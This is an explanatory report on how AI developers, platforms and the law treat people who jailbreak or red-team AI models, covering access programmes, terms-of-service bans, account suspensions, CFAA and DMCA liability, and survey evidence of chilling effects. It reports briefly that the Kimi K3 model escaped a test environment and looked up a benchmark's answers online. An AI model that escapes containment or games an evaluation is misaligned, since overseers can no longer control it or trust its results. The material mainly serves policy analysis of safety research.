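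The checks also exclude anyone who won't reveal their identity to Anthropic. Pseudonymous testers such as Pliny the Liberator would have to give their legal names. Members must normally also let Anthropic retain their data to check for misuse. That may be unacceptable to someone analysing a client's confidential files, although some organisations are exempt.

Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment, including whether a government could force the applicant to hand over access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns are understandable for a powerful hacking tool, but they mean careful conduct alone isn't enough to qualify. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

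People who study jailbreaks may gain little from Anthropic's verification programme. It lets members use Claude to test other software with fewer interruptions. Anthropic's usage policy still applies in full, so approval to attack a company's network with Claude doesn't allow members to attack Claude's own safeguards.

Both companies say they want to help defenders while denying criminals the same abilities. Neither presents its programme as a response to a published jailbreak. For many professionals, such a programme is better than a filter with no exceptions.

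### Leaving hacking out of the training data

A developer that releases a model's weights can't rely on filters or identity checks, because people can run the model on their own computers. The developer can instead try to make the model worse at dangerous tasks before release. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the model's training text and practice tasks but kept general programming.

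Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws. A similar version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills scored 90.5%, and the earlier Kimi K3 scored 33.3% (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). Moonshot thus gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have had. A model that is good at programming will be fairly good at hacking, even if nobody teaches it hacking directly.

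Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and its results fit that aim. By its count, the cuts moved Kimi from ahead of DeepSeek's rival open-weight model, which scored 85.7%, to behind it. Attackers lose little if they can download DeepSeek's model instead, but Moonshot avoided giving them a better one.

Several events could have prompted the decision. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined the earlier model's hacking abilities. In August, K3 escaped a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online. A week before the new release, China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools. Moonshot doesn't name any of these as the reason, so it would be wrong to count the cuts as a crackdown on a reported jailbreak.

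Removing an ability in training removes it for every user, and an identity check can't restore it for defenders. Both researchers and attackers can retrain an open-weight model on hacking material.

### What the terms forbid

Besides filtering requests, a company can act against the people who send them, within the limits set by its terms of service. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney all prohibited jailbreaking or similar tests. Several of these companies also publicly encouraged independent research but didn't explain which tests they would accept.

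Companies revise these clauses often, but the versions from 2024 and 2025 show how they differed.

- **OpenAI's** terms forbade users to bypass its protective measures or safety mitigations. The clause itself contained no exception for research.
- **Anthropic's** usage policy forbade jailbreaking to get harmful output without the company's prior authorisation.
- **Google's** general terms forbade jailbreaking except as part of its own safety and bug testing programmes.
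- **xAI's** policy told users not to circumvent safeguards unless they belonged to its official red team or had its approval.
- **Meta's** policy for its downloadable Llama models forbade deliberately circumventing or removing safety measures. Meta could not easily see what people did with copies on their own machines.
- **Midjourney**, which makes an image generator, added warnings about copyright. It told users who knowingly infringed copyright, at a cost to the company, that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

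Google, Anthropic and xAI allowed some testing with their permission. But a critic who expects to embarrass a company may not want to ask it first. Someone who finds a serious flaw without asking has still broken the terms and has to hope the company will be grateful rather than angry. Longpre and colleagues describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, but many of the researchers they knew were still wary of testing its models.

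X, the social network that carries xAI's chatbot Grok, adopted stricter terms that took effect on 15 January 2026. PiunikaWeb reports that they ban jailbreaking, prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that a model will read) and "prompt engineering" intended to override safety controls, and that violators can lose their accounts. Many jailbreakers publish on X, so a banned tester could lose an audience as well as access to Grok. The clause appears to cover attacks on X's own AI rather than posts about other companies' models.

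Shortly before those terms took effect, Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a forum with more than 229,000 users. Reddit cited its rule against interfering with normal use of the site but did not name a particular jailbreak, and users said it gave no warning. PiunikaWeb sees a coordinated effort by the big platforms, mainly because they acted at about the same time. The forum's members included people testing safeguards as well as people who just wanted forbidden content. Some members moved to Discord and decentralised platforms. Companies that had watched the forum for new techniques may now find them harder to spot.

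OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many companies' models through one account, requires approval before any red teaming. Under its *Red Teaming* policy, a tester must describe the project, the models, the planned techniques and the timetable. Approval usually takes five business days and is at OpenRouter's discretion. Unapproved testing can lead to a ban from the whole platform, which would also cut off access to models the tester never attacked.

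OpenRouter's stated reason is that most model makers' terms do not allow red teaming. Its approval process can help testers, because OpenRouter coordinates with the model makers so that they don't flag the account. But testers often choose each technique after seeing how the last one failed, so it is hard for them to describe their plan in advance.

### Suspended accounts

Longpre and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended public-interest researchers' accounts, with Midjourney doing so most often. Longpre and colleagues withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't check how many cases there were or whether the companies had good reasons.

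The main public case is Reid Southen, a film artist who tested whether Midjourney would reproduce copyrighted images. The company suspended Southen repeatedly without warning or explanation. In a 2024 article, Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reported that the first ban came after Southen published early results, and another came after more results from a new account. Longpre and colleagues add that suspensions without refunds soon cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and that bans on payment cards and email addresses made it hard to return.

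This is the clearest example of a company punishing someone after a published finding, though the finding concerned copyright rather than dangerous abilities. Most of the evidence comes from Southen, who also co-wrote the paper by Longpre and colleagues. Still, repeated bans after repeated publications are hard to explain as a series of classifier mistakes.

In a more recent case, OpenAI seems to have banned a security researcher by mistake. The researcher, known as @log4j, reported on 23 October 2026 that OpenAI had closed their account, which held about $500 in credit, for "Cyber Abuse". 凤凰网 reports that @log4j had been using OpenAI's tools to examine the software in their own Samsung television, and had posted about the work two days earlier. OpenAI restored the account 11 days after the ban and apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" it. An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon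 wrote that the company had never banned reverse engineering and that such blocks were mostly accidents, because the boundary is hard to draw.

The public post came just before the ban, but it was about a television, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to object to it. An automatic flag on the work itself more likely caused the ban. Either way, the person loses the account, and a researcher who hears of the case may conclude that even lawful work on their own property is risky.

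People with less of a public following may find it harder to get a mistake corrected. In the forum post *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter described losing a ChatGPT account after pasting in the résumés of security job candidates. OpenAI rejected the appeal with a standard message and said it would consider no further appeals. The recruiter's story is unverified, and two cases can't show that public attention decides appeals, though people understandably suspect it does.

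A company shouldn't ban people because of a single classifier alert. In the invented example above, only about 3% of blocked requests were harmful after the developer lowered the cutoff. If each request came from a different person, automatically banning everyone whose request was blocked would punish about 30 innocent people for each attacker. A company needs more evidence, such as repeated attempts or signs of a real victim.

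Companies often have evidence of actual misuse when they ban accounts. OpenAI, for example, described closing accounts that Russian-speaking criminals had used to build tools for controlling computers they had broken into. The company found no sign that its models had given the group abilities unavailable elsewhere. Counting such bans as part of a crackdown on researchers would greatly exaggerate the problem.

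### Why companies find it hard to make exceptions

OpenAI illustrates the difficulty with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to fix the flaws or a thief who wants to use them. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with that research might look very much like a request for help with a poison.

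Asking users to explain their requests helps only a little, because attackers lie. The hackers who misused Claude Code in 2025 pretended to work for a security company. A genuine research job doesn't make someone safe either. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports a case in which the concern was about the researchers.

Some bypasses could also cause serious harm before anyone understands them, so a developer that waits to learn a user's intentions may act too late to prevent it.

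Filters are easier to justify than bans because a company can block a dangerous answer without deciding whether the person asking is a criminal. Before it closes an account, the company has usually already blocked the suspicious request, so it can first check the account's history or ask the owner what happened. If the owner turns out to be a researcher, the company can keep blocking dangerous answers while leaving the account open for other uses.

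## Whether researchers hold back, and what the evidence shows

The most likely penalty for a jailbreaker is losing an account. A lawsuit or criminal charge is much less likely but could do far more harm, and researchers have to consider all three before publishing. Surveys and interviews show that many security researchers fear legal trouble and that some have dropped work because of it. There is much less evidence about people who test AI models, and very little from after the June 2026 shutdown.

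### What a researcher risks

*The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) describes interviews with computer researchers in the United States and Britain, who mentioned contract law far more often than any other legal risk because studying a system often breaks its terms of service. A company that sued an AI tester on this ground would usually have to show that the breach had cost it money, which is hard if the tester sent a few hundred prompts and reported the result. But even a weak legal threat takes time and money to answer, and the researchers found such threats disruptive even when nobody followed through on them.

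Criminal law can apply to a jailbreak's output as well as its method. Longpre and colleagues warn that deliberately getting a model to produce certain material, especially images, is illegal in some places even for testers. A company's promise not to sue doesn't protect them from prosecution. A company that disputes a finding might also sue for defamation.

Researchers can also suffer losses outside court. An account ban can stop a researcher's unrelated work, and public attacks can do harm, as when the administration reportedly dismissed Katie Moussouris as a "radical Democrat". One researcher told Pisaniello and colleagues about a university that closed entire research programmes and laid people off under political pressure.

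### Is jailbreaking a computer crime?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US law against hacking. Its central rule forbids obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. Courts apply the rule to practically any computer connected to the internet, so it covers the servers that run commercial AI models. Prosecutors can bring charges, and companies can sue if they meet certain conditions, such as a loss of at least $5,000. Good intentions are no defence, because courts ask whether a person meant to gain access, not whether they meant harm (Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*).

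For years courts disagreed about whether someone could exceed authorized access just by breaking a website's terms of service. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) examined what this disagreement meant for people who attack AI systems to study them. If breaking the terms were enough, almost everyone who jailbroke a commercial model without permission would risk prosecution.

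Two court decisions made prosecution for breaking a website's terms much less likely. One was *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), in which university researchers wanted to test job websites for discrimination by creating fake profiles, which the sites' terms forbade. A federal judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that breaking a consumer website's terms was not in itself a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The researchers' plans closely resembled uninvited AI testing, but a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

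The Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) does bind them. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, had searched a police database for a licence plate in exchange for money, although his department allowed him to use the database only for police work. The Court held that he had not violated the CFAA, because he was entitled to enter the database, even for a forbidden purpose. According to Proskauer's *Supreme Court Ends Long-Running Circuit Split over CFAA Exceeds Authorized Access Issue* (2021), the Court treated exceeding access as entering a part of a system that the user has no right to enter, and called this a "gates-up-or-down" test.

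The Court left open whether a contract could ever count as a gate. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, thinks that under the opinion a company can't easily make it a crime to break its rules about use just by wording them cleverly.

Most jailbreakers have an ordinary account with the company whose model they test. They are allowed to use the chat page, so their liability depends on whether a prompt that gets past a safety filter takes them into another part of the system. Albert and colleagues find support for both answers in *Van Buren*. Some passages suggest that a person must enter a forbidden area, and a jailbreaker never leaves the chat window. Albert and colleagues compare this to a thief who talks through a closed door and tricks someone inside into revealing a secret. Other passages refer only to obtaining information that is off limits, and a court might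 decide that a safety filter puts an answer off limits. They conclude that the case for liability is reasonable but not certain.

The law professor Ido Kilovaty is more confident that the CFAA applies. *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (Kilovaty, 2024) argues that a model's restrictions are a barrier made of code, and that bypassing them is unauthorized access. He compares a jailbreak to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a command that makes a database reveal or change its records. He thinks it matters little whether the information was already stored or the model generated it on the spot.

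That difference seems more important than Kilovaty allows. The Supreme Court's examples were files, folders and databases, all of which a company can close to a user. A prompt that extracts another customer's data fits those examples well, but a newly written answer about explosives was never stored in a place the company had closed. Kilovaty also acknowledges the legal scholar Orin Kerr's distinction between a real barrier and a "speed bump". If a user can get past a filter by rewording a request, the filter looks more like a speed bump. Tech Policy Lab's *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* argues that hacking requires a break-in, and that doing something odd to a system isn't necessarily one.

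A researcher who opens a new account after a ban has a weaker legal defense. The company has withdrawn its permission, so a court could find that the researcher is no longer authorized to use any part of the service. Checking whether the company fixed a flaw may therefore be legally riskier than finding the flaw was.

The CFAA also has rules against damaging computers. Courts generally don't treat disclosing information as damage, so these rules are unlikely to cover a jailbreak that only produces an answer. They could cover an attack that stopped the model from working for other people.

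In a February 2024 court filing, OpenAI said the *New York Times* had "hacked" ChatGPT with "deceptive prompts" that broke its terms. The *Times* was gathering evidence against the company rather than testing safeguards, and OpenAI was asking a judge to dismiss parts of the newspaper's copyright lawsuit rather than suing under the CFAA. Still, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, cite the filing as a reason to take the legal risk seriously.

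### What the Justice Department promised

In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022) adds that the department would also decline most cases based only on a breach of contract. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer-crime specialists before bringing any CFAA charge, and must inform the deputy attorney general if they want to proceed against the specialists' advice, according to Legal News (2022). Someone who looks for flaws to extort the owner does not count as a good-faith researcher.

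The policy makes a federal prosecution of a careful jailbreaker very unlikely while it remains in force. But as JD Supra's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* points out, it has no effect on private lawsuits under the CFAA. It also does not bind state prosecutors, and California, where several leading AI companies are based, has a very similar law. The Justice Department can also change the policy without asking Congress.

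The policy also does not clearly cover every kind of AI testing. It protects people who look for a "security flaw or vulnerability", which could reasonably include getting a model to write hacking code but may not include showing that a chatbot gives racist advice. Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) quotes a letter in which the department's computer-crime section raised a similar problem in copyright law. The section supported protection for research on harmful AI outputs and warned that an existing exemption for security research might be too narrow.

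Researchers outside the United States face other laws. The researchers Park and Thomas interviewed also worried about Britain's Computer Misuse Act, which the British government committed in late 2025 to revise. *Accepted Practices for Good-Faith Security Research*, a guide from the advocacy project disclose.io, lists Belgium, Malta, the Netherlands and Portugal as the European Union members that have put protections for security research into law.

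### How a crackdown could change the decision

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these risks might affect a researcher who has found a jailbreak. Suppose publishing it has a value of 10 to the researcher, in credit and the satisfaction of warning people. Publishing also carries a 5% chance of losing an account the researcher needs, a loss of 60, and a 1% chance of a lawsuit, a loss of 400. The expected losses are 3 and 4, so the net value of publishing is 10 − 3 − 4 = 3. A private report to the developer has a value of 2, because it brings less credit but much less risk, so the researcher publishes.

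Then a government shuts down a model over a reported jailbreak. The researcher now sees a 2% chance that publishing will lead to another crackdown, and puts the loss from one at 200. That loss includes any blame, the researcher's own loss of access, and harm to other users, to the extent the researcher cares about it. The new risk lowers the expected value of publishing by 4, to −1, so the researcher reports privately instead.

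| Invented example | Publish | Report privately | Stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crackdown | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After it, if only publication seems risky | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| After it, if private reports seem equally risky | −1 | −2 | 0 |

If only publication seems risky, researchers report the finding privately to the developer, who can still fix the problem. The research isn't lost, but other companies and users don't get the warning. Even a small perceived risk is enough to cause this switch, because private reporting becomes the better choice once the chance of a crackdown exceeds 0.5%.

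With the same numbers, the amount of research might fall less than the amount of publication. The value of the researcher's best option has dropped from 3 to 2. A project that takes effort worth 1 is still worth doing, and one that takes effort worth 4 never was. The researcher gives up only projects that take effort worth between 2 and 3.

But Amazon's report in June 2026 was private. A researcher who concludes from that case that private reports are as likely as public ones to bring a crackdown will see both as worse than silence. In this example, that happens once the chance of a crackdown exceeds 1.5% for both. The researcher then doesn't report the finding and has little reason to look for another.

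Protecting researchers from lawsuits could help even though it doesn't make a crackdown less likely. Removing the 1% chance of a lawsuit raises the value of publishing from −1 to 3. If publishing is the only option that seems risky, the researcher goes back to publishing.

In practice, researchers don't know these probabilities, and a dramatic case may make a crackdown seem likelier than it is. Average losses also understate how much the fear of ruin deters people. A self-employed tester who could lose their home in a lawsuit may refuse a 1% risk that a large company would ignore.

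### What surveys of security researchers found

Surveys can show how often researchers feel afraid and whether they remember changing their plans. Three have asked about legal threats. The first came from a working group convened by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department. NTIA's *2016 Vulnerability Management & Disclosure* (2016) reports the results. *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, 2017) describes the second, which a team at the University of California, San Diego, ran. Two journalists, Doe and Whittaker, ran the third and reported it in *Under Pressure* (2026).

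| Survey | Who answered | Feared legal action | Said fear affected their work | Had received a legal threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA | 414 researchers | 60% | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |
| Gamero-Garrido and colleagues | 110 researchers | 49% | About 26% | 22% |
| Doe and Whittaker | 90 researchers, 22 journalists | No comparable figure | 44%, including fear of criminals | About half |

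Fear was common in all three surveys, but it often didn't stop people from reporting flaws. In the NTIA survey, 92% of researchers said they used some form of coordinated disclosure, although 60% worried about legal action when they disclosed. Threatpost's *Bug Hunters Prefer Communication Over Compensation* quotes the working group's conclusion that fear of legal action "is not a barrier per se" but may change how researchers disclose. This fits the invented example, in which the researcher tries another way to disclose before giving up. Frustration was the main reason researchers in the survey went public, so a company that ignores private reports may get more publicity than one that answers them.

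Gamero-Garrido and colleagues tried harder to separate legal fear from other reasons for dropping a project. They asked researchers whether they had avoided a product because of legal concerns, and mixed this question with four about ordinary obstacles, such as a lack of data or computing power. Respondents were 1.5 times as likely to agree strongly with the legal reason as with the others. About half had feared legal action at some point, and 52.7% of those said the fear had made them change or abandon a project, which is about 26% of all respondents, the figure in the table.

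In their written answers, more than 15 people said they had stopped studying certain targets. One had "sat on a vuln [vulnerability] for a decade", and another had destroyed their notes. Others published anonymously or passed their findings to a journalist, so the public still got the information.

The survey has weaknesses that could bias its results in either direction. Only about 8% of the 1,369 people invited are in the final sample, and those with a grievance may have been more willing to answer. But the team found its candidates through recent posts on security mailing lists, so it would have missed many people who had already given up. Some answers were hard to reconcile, since a quarter of those who said they had never feared legal action also said that legal concerns had made them avoid a target. Perhaps they avoided it early enough that they never felt afraid.

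The same team also tested how companies treat people who ask permission first. Four researchers wrote to 75 makers of consumer technology asking to test a product. In the 53 cases the team could analyse, companies granted 13 of 33 requests from academics and 2 of 20 from independent researchers. Most companies never answered the independent researchers. Some that agreed set conditions, and four companies wanted editorial control over the published report.

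The team had trouble recruiting researchers to send the letters. Three people agreed and then withdrew, two of them because they feared retaliation from companies that worked with them or funded their projects. These are only three cases, but they are direct evidence of researchers giving up a lawful activity. Such evidence is rarer in this field than statements that other researchers might do so.

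In Doe and Whittaker's survey, 63% of those who received a legal threat did not withdraw or change their work. Among researchers who received threats from criminals, including death threats, 85% changed nothing. Many respondents didn't believe the criminals' threats, whereas a legal threat may lead an employer to order a retraction to avoid a lawsuit, or a researcher without a lawyer to retract to be safe. This may explain the gap, although the two figures cover somewhat different groups.

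The journalists recruited respondents through their own sites and social media, and they warn that the sample isn't random. The survey also reached people who were still in the field or close enough to it to see the announcement, so a high rate of persistence among them doesn't show how many others left.

### What interviews add

Interviews can trace how a threat led to a decision, which a yes-or-no question can't. In the largest such study, *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers with experience of legal risk, covering 130 projects and incidents over more than three decades. They also interviewed eight professionals who had together supported thousands of researchers.

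The researchers described abandoning projects, withholding findings and avoiding whole subjects. Some kept flaws secret because they were afraid to report them, which Park and Thomas call stockpiling. A stockpile can attract criminals and spies. One researcher said a stranger had offered a large sum for their stockpile and their silence. The researcher refused but admitted considering it. A chilling effect can therefore do more damage than leaving a flaw unreported, because someone else may buy the flaw and use it.

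Other researchers carried on. Many saw their work as a public service, and some felt a duty to report flaws they had found by accident. Lawyers often helped, and sometimes a company dropped its threat as soon as a lawyer got involved. University lawyers were less reliable, because their job was to protect the university. Researchers who had worked in both universities and industry generally felt safer in industry.

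Park and Thomas chose people because they had encountered legal risk, so their study is good evidence that stockpiling happens but not of how common it is. *Above the Parapets* (2026), a post on disclose.io's blog, overstates the result when it claims that the study found stockpiling "at scale". The Center for Democracy & Technology found similar behaviour in earlier interviews. Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities* reports that some of those researchers used intermediaries and others withheld public disclosure altogether.

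### What AI researchers have reported

Security researchers and AI testers share many legal worries. But a security researcher can often buy a product and test it at home, while someone testing a commercial AI model usually needs the company's servers, so the company can see the work as it happens and stop it.

Fear of a ban seems to affect which models researchers test. Longpre and colleagues found that most of the research they knew of in 2024 concerned OpenAI's models or Meta's Llama. They say Llama is popular partly because researchers can run it on their own computers, without an account that someone could close. If so, fear of a ban moves testing towards open-weight models, and other companies' products get less scrutiny than their importance deserves. But Llama was also free and easy to examine in detail, so we can't tell from its popularity alone how much fear mattered.

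Better evidence comes from a paper on Masterkey, a system that Deng, Liu and colleagues built to jailbreak chatbots automatically. The paper isn't about chilling effects, but in a passage that the Hacking Policy Council quotes, the researchers say they ran only "a small experiment" in one case because repeated attempts risked account suspension and ran into limits on how many requests they could send. They still published at a leading security conference, but with less data than they might have collected. It isn't possible to tell whether the threat of a ban or the request limits, which are a legitimate technical restriction, held them back more.

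The artist and online-safety researcher Tim Boucher gives a fuller account of stopping in *On the Need for DMCA Exemptions for AI Red Teaming*. Boucher describes finding that an image generator would readily produce nude pictures of people who had not consented. The company had no private channel for reports, so Boucher published the finding. A journalist reproduced it two weeks later, and the company suspended Boucher's account. Another journalist then found that the flaw remained.

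Boucher did not open a new account to run more tests, for fear of liability under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which makes this a concrete example of abandoned research. But Boucher wrote the statement with the Hacking Policy Council, which was campaigning to change that law. Boucher says they learned about the legal risk only after publishing, and would not have published had they known earlier. Learning about the law was enough to deter Boucher from further tests, although the company had not threatened to sue. Campaigners who warn researchers about a legal risk, even accurately, may therefore add to the chill they are trying to end.

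### The open letter

In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for legal and technical protection for independent testing. Klyman and colleagues, some of whom organised the letter, say the signatories wanted AI safety research to have protections like those for ordinary security research. The Hacking Policy Council later presented the letter to the US Copyright Office as evidence of "broad marketplace concern" and a likely chilling effect.

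The letter is good evidence that many people who knew the field thought the rules were a problem, and that this view went well beyond the original safe harbor paper's 23 authors. It is poor evidence that researchers held back, because nobody asked the signatories whether they had dropped a project, and some may have signed out of sympathy for colleagues without having changed anything themselves. It is also unknown how many people saw the letter and declined to sign. The Copyright Office was not persuaded.

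Longpre and colleagues acknowledge another bias in their testimony. They and the people they work with had all chosen to do safety research, so they could not speak for people whom legal uncertainty had kept out of the field. This could lead them to understate any chilling effect. Their campaign for safe harbors could lead them to overstate it, because they may be more likely to notice and repeat stories of fear. The letter and the paper don't show which bias is larger.

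### After June 2026

Park and Thomas finished their interviews in January 2026, and Doe and Whittaker closed their survey the same month. The Fable 5 shutdown came five months later, so neither study can show how researchers reacted to it. Most of the early warnings about the shutdown's effects were predictions, and many were about AI companies rather than independent testers.

People kept publishing. UK AISI announced new universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and FAR.AI released its comparison of four companies' safeguards that summer. In August the programmer Simon Willison (2026) publicly discussed a failure in one of Claude Code's safety mechanisms. These cases are evidence against a chill strong enough to silence almost everybody.

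This evidence doesn't rule out a weaker chilling effect. Established organisations such as UK AISI and FAR.AI have far less to fear than a student with one account and no lawyer. Published work also doesn't show who stopped publishing. Suppose 100 people were publishing jailbreaks before the shutdown. If 20 of them stopped and the publicity attracted 30 newcomers, the total would still rise to 110.

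A small chilling effect would also be hard to see in monthly figures. If people normally publish about 20 jailbreaks a month, chance will often move the count by four or five, so a real fall of a fifth, to 16, would look like a slow month. Over six months, the same fall would reduce the total from 120 to 96, which is harder to dismiss as chance.

A useful count of jailbreak reports would follow the same researchers from before June 2026 and compare their reports on commercial models with those on open-weight models, which people can test without risking an account. It would also include private reports, which only companies and the platforms that handle their reports can count. If public reports about commercial models fell while private ones rose, researchers were probably reporting privately instead of publicly. If both fell, and the models had not become much harder to break, some researchers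 were probably keeping their findings to themselves or no longer looking.

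## What copyright exemptions for security research achieved

Tim Boucher gave up testing an image generator for fear of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998 largely to fight digital piracy. Security researchers had complained about the same law for more than two decades. They eventually won an exemption from part of it, and in 2023 people who test AI models asked for one too.

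### How a law against piracy reached security research

Section 1201 of the act makes it illegal to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to" a copyrighted work. A measure effectively controls access if people normally need something the copyright owner has authorised, such as a password or decryption key, to get at the work. Circumventing it means decrypting the work, or bypassing, removing or disabling the measure, without the owner's permission. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), Congress feared that people could use digital technology to make and spread near-perfect copies on a vast scale.

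The law affects security research because software is a copyrighted work, and manufacturers lock the software in many of their products. A researcher who wants to know whether a stranger could disable a car's brakes may first have to decrypt the program that controls them. Doing so breaks a lock, even if the researcher owns the car and has no interest in selling copies of the program. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether breaking the lock is illegal when no copyright infringement follows.

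NTIA's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024), the agency's formal advice to the Copyright Office, criticizes software vendors for using access controls to resist research that could find flaws in their products.

A copyright owner who sues can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention, without proving any financial loss. If a court treated every jailbreak prompt as a separate act, someone who sent 1,000 prompts could owe between $200,000 and $2.5 million. Circumvention is also a crime if it is wilful and done for financial gain.

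A separate part of Section 1201 bans supplying tools designed mainly to break digital locks. Researchers who publish working attack code also have to worry about this rule.

Congress included a permanent exception for security testing, but it requires permission from the owner or operator of the computer. In deciding whether the exception applies, a court must also consider whether the tester used the results solely to protect that owner or shared them directly with the developer. The exception is much more useful to a company hired to test a bank's network than to an academic who plans to publish.

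### The Felten case

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a group of record and technology companies, invited the public to attack its new technologies for protecting music. Most were watermarks, faint signals hidden in a recording to control how people could copy or play it. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and colleagues from Princeton, Rice University and Xerox reported defeating all four watermarks. They passed up the prize money because accepting it would have required them to keep their methods secret.

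The team planned to present a paper at a workshop in Pittsburgh in April 2001. About two weeks beforehand, a Recording Industry Association of America executive warned Felten by letter that publication could lead to legal action under the DMCA and the terms of the challenge. The researchers withdrew the paper. In June, with help from EFF, they asked a federal court to rule that they could publish. The association said it had never intended to sue, and the team presented the paper at another conference in August. A judge dismissed the case in November because nobody was still threatening the researchers.

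Felten's case became the standard example of the DMCA suppressing research because a single letter stopped a scientific paper before any court had considered the dispute. The delay lasted less than four months, but a researcher without Felten's Princeton job or free lawyers might never have published.

The threat against Felten probably rested on the rule against supplying tools for breaking locks, which the record companies could try to apply to his paper. That rule was already in force when his team attacked the watermarks in September and early October 2000, while the ban on breaking locks took effect only on 28 October. The exemption that security researchers later won covers only the act of breaking a lock, so it might not have protected the paper.

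### An exemption that expires every three years

Congress authorized the Librarian of Congress to suspend the ban on breaking digital locks for particular kinds of work, for three years at a time. Anyone can petition for an exemption, but its supporters must show that the ban is hurting lawful uses of those works or is likely to in the next three years. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, collects written comments, holds hearings and consults NTIA before advising the Librarian. The first round, in 2000, produced two exemptions. In 2024 the Register recommended more than two dozen.

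Renewing an exemption is usually easy, but somebody has to ask. In August 2026, Michael Weinberg, who runs a technology law centre at New York University, asked to renew one that lets people use other companies' materials in their 3D printers. Weinberg's *Keep 3D Printers Unlocked* (2026) reports that nobody objected, and that by the end of October the Copyright Office had announced that it intended to renew the exemption. In the 2024 round, nobody petitioned to renew an exemption that let people with physical disabilities use alternative controls for video games, so the Register of Copyrights did not include it among the renewals.

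The first exemptions for security research were narrow. In 2006 the Librarian of Congress allowed people to test copy-protected music CDs for security flaws, after Sony BMG sold discs that secretly installed risky software on buyers' computers. The Librarian granted the first broad exemption in 2015 and loosened its restrictions in later rulemakings.

| Year | What researchers could test | Effect of breaking another law |
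|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Voting machines immediately; consumer devices, cars and some medical devices after a year | The researcher lost the exemption |
| 2018 | Any lawfully acquired device, or another party's computer system with its owner's or operator's permission | The researcher lost the exemption |
| 2021 | No change | The researcher kept the exemption but could face liability under the other law |
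| 2024 | No change | No change |

The 2021 change made the exemption more dependable. Before then, a researcher who broke an unrelated rule while studying a device could face a copyright claim as well as the penalty for breaking that rule.

The exemption now covers bypassing a digital lock on a computer program solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith. Researchers must work in an environment designed to avoid harming anyone. They must use what they learn mainly to make that type of device or its users safer, and must not use or keep the information in a way that helps anyone infringe copyright.

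Researchers who meet all these conditions can still face claims under computer-crime law. The company can also sue them for breach of contract if they agreed to terms of service that forbid taking the product apart.

The Librarian's exemptions also don't suspend the rule against supplying tools, so a researcher may be free to break a lock but not to give a colleague the program that does it. NTIA warns that most people who qualify for an exemption need someone else's help to use it, and that without this help exemptions risk becoming "a de facto nullity". This is a bigger problem for a sociologist who wants to check a product for bias than for security specialists, who can often write their own tools.

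### Did the exemption lead to more research?

No study appears to have measured whether the exemption encouraged security research. Its staggered start makes a test possible, because it covered cars and consumer devices about two years before it covered most industrial equipment. If it encouraged research, the number of published findings about cars should have risen faster than the number about factory controllers between late 2016 and late 2018, and the gap should have narrowed afterwards. The comparison would be rough, because car makers were also starting bug bounties in those years and adding internet connections that gave researchers more to attack.

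Voting machines show how hard it is to give the exemption credit. In 2017 DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, held its first public event for taking voting machines apart, and participants found flaws within hours. The event would have been legally riskier without the exemption. But researchers had studied voting machines before 2015. In 2006, a Princeton team that included Felten published serious flaws in one.

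Researchers who rely on the exemption still want it. In *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* (2026), Michael Specter of Georgia Tech lists voting machines, phones and home routers among the devices he tests. The petition cites many official actions to protect consumers that began with flaws independent researchers found. This is good evidence that the research is valuable, though it doesn't show how much of it depended on the exemption.

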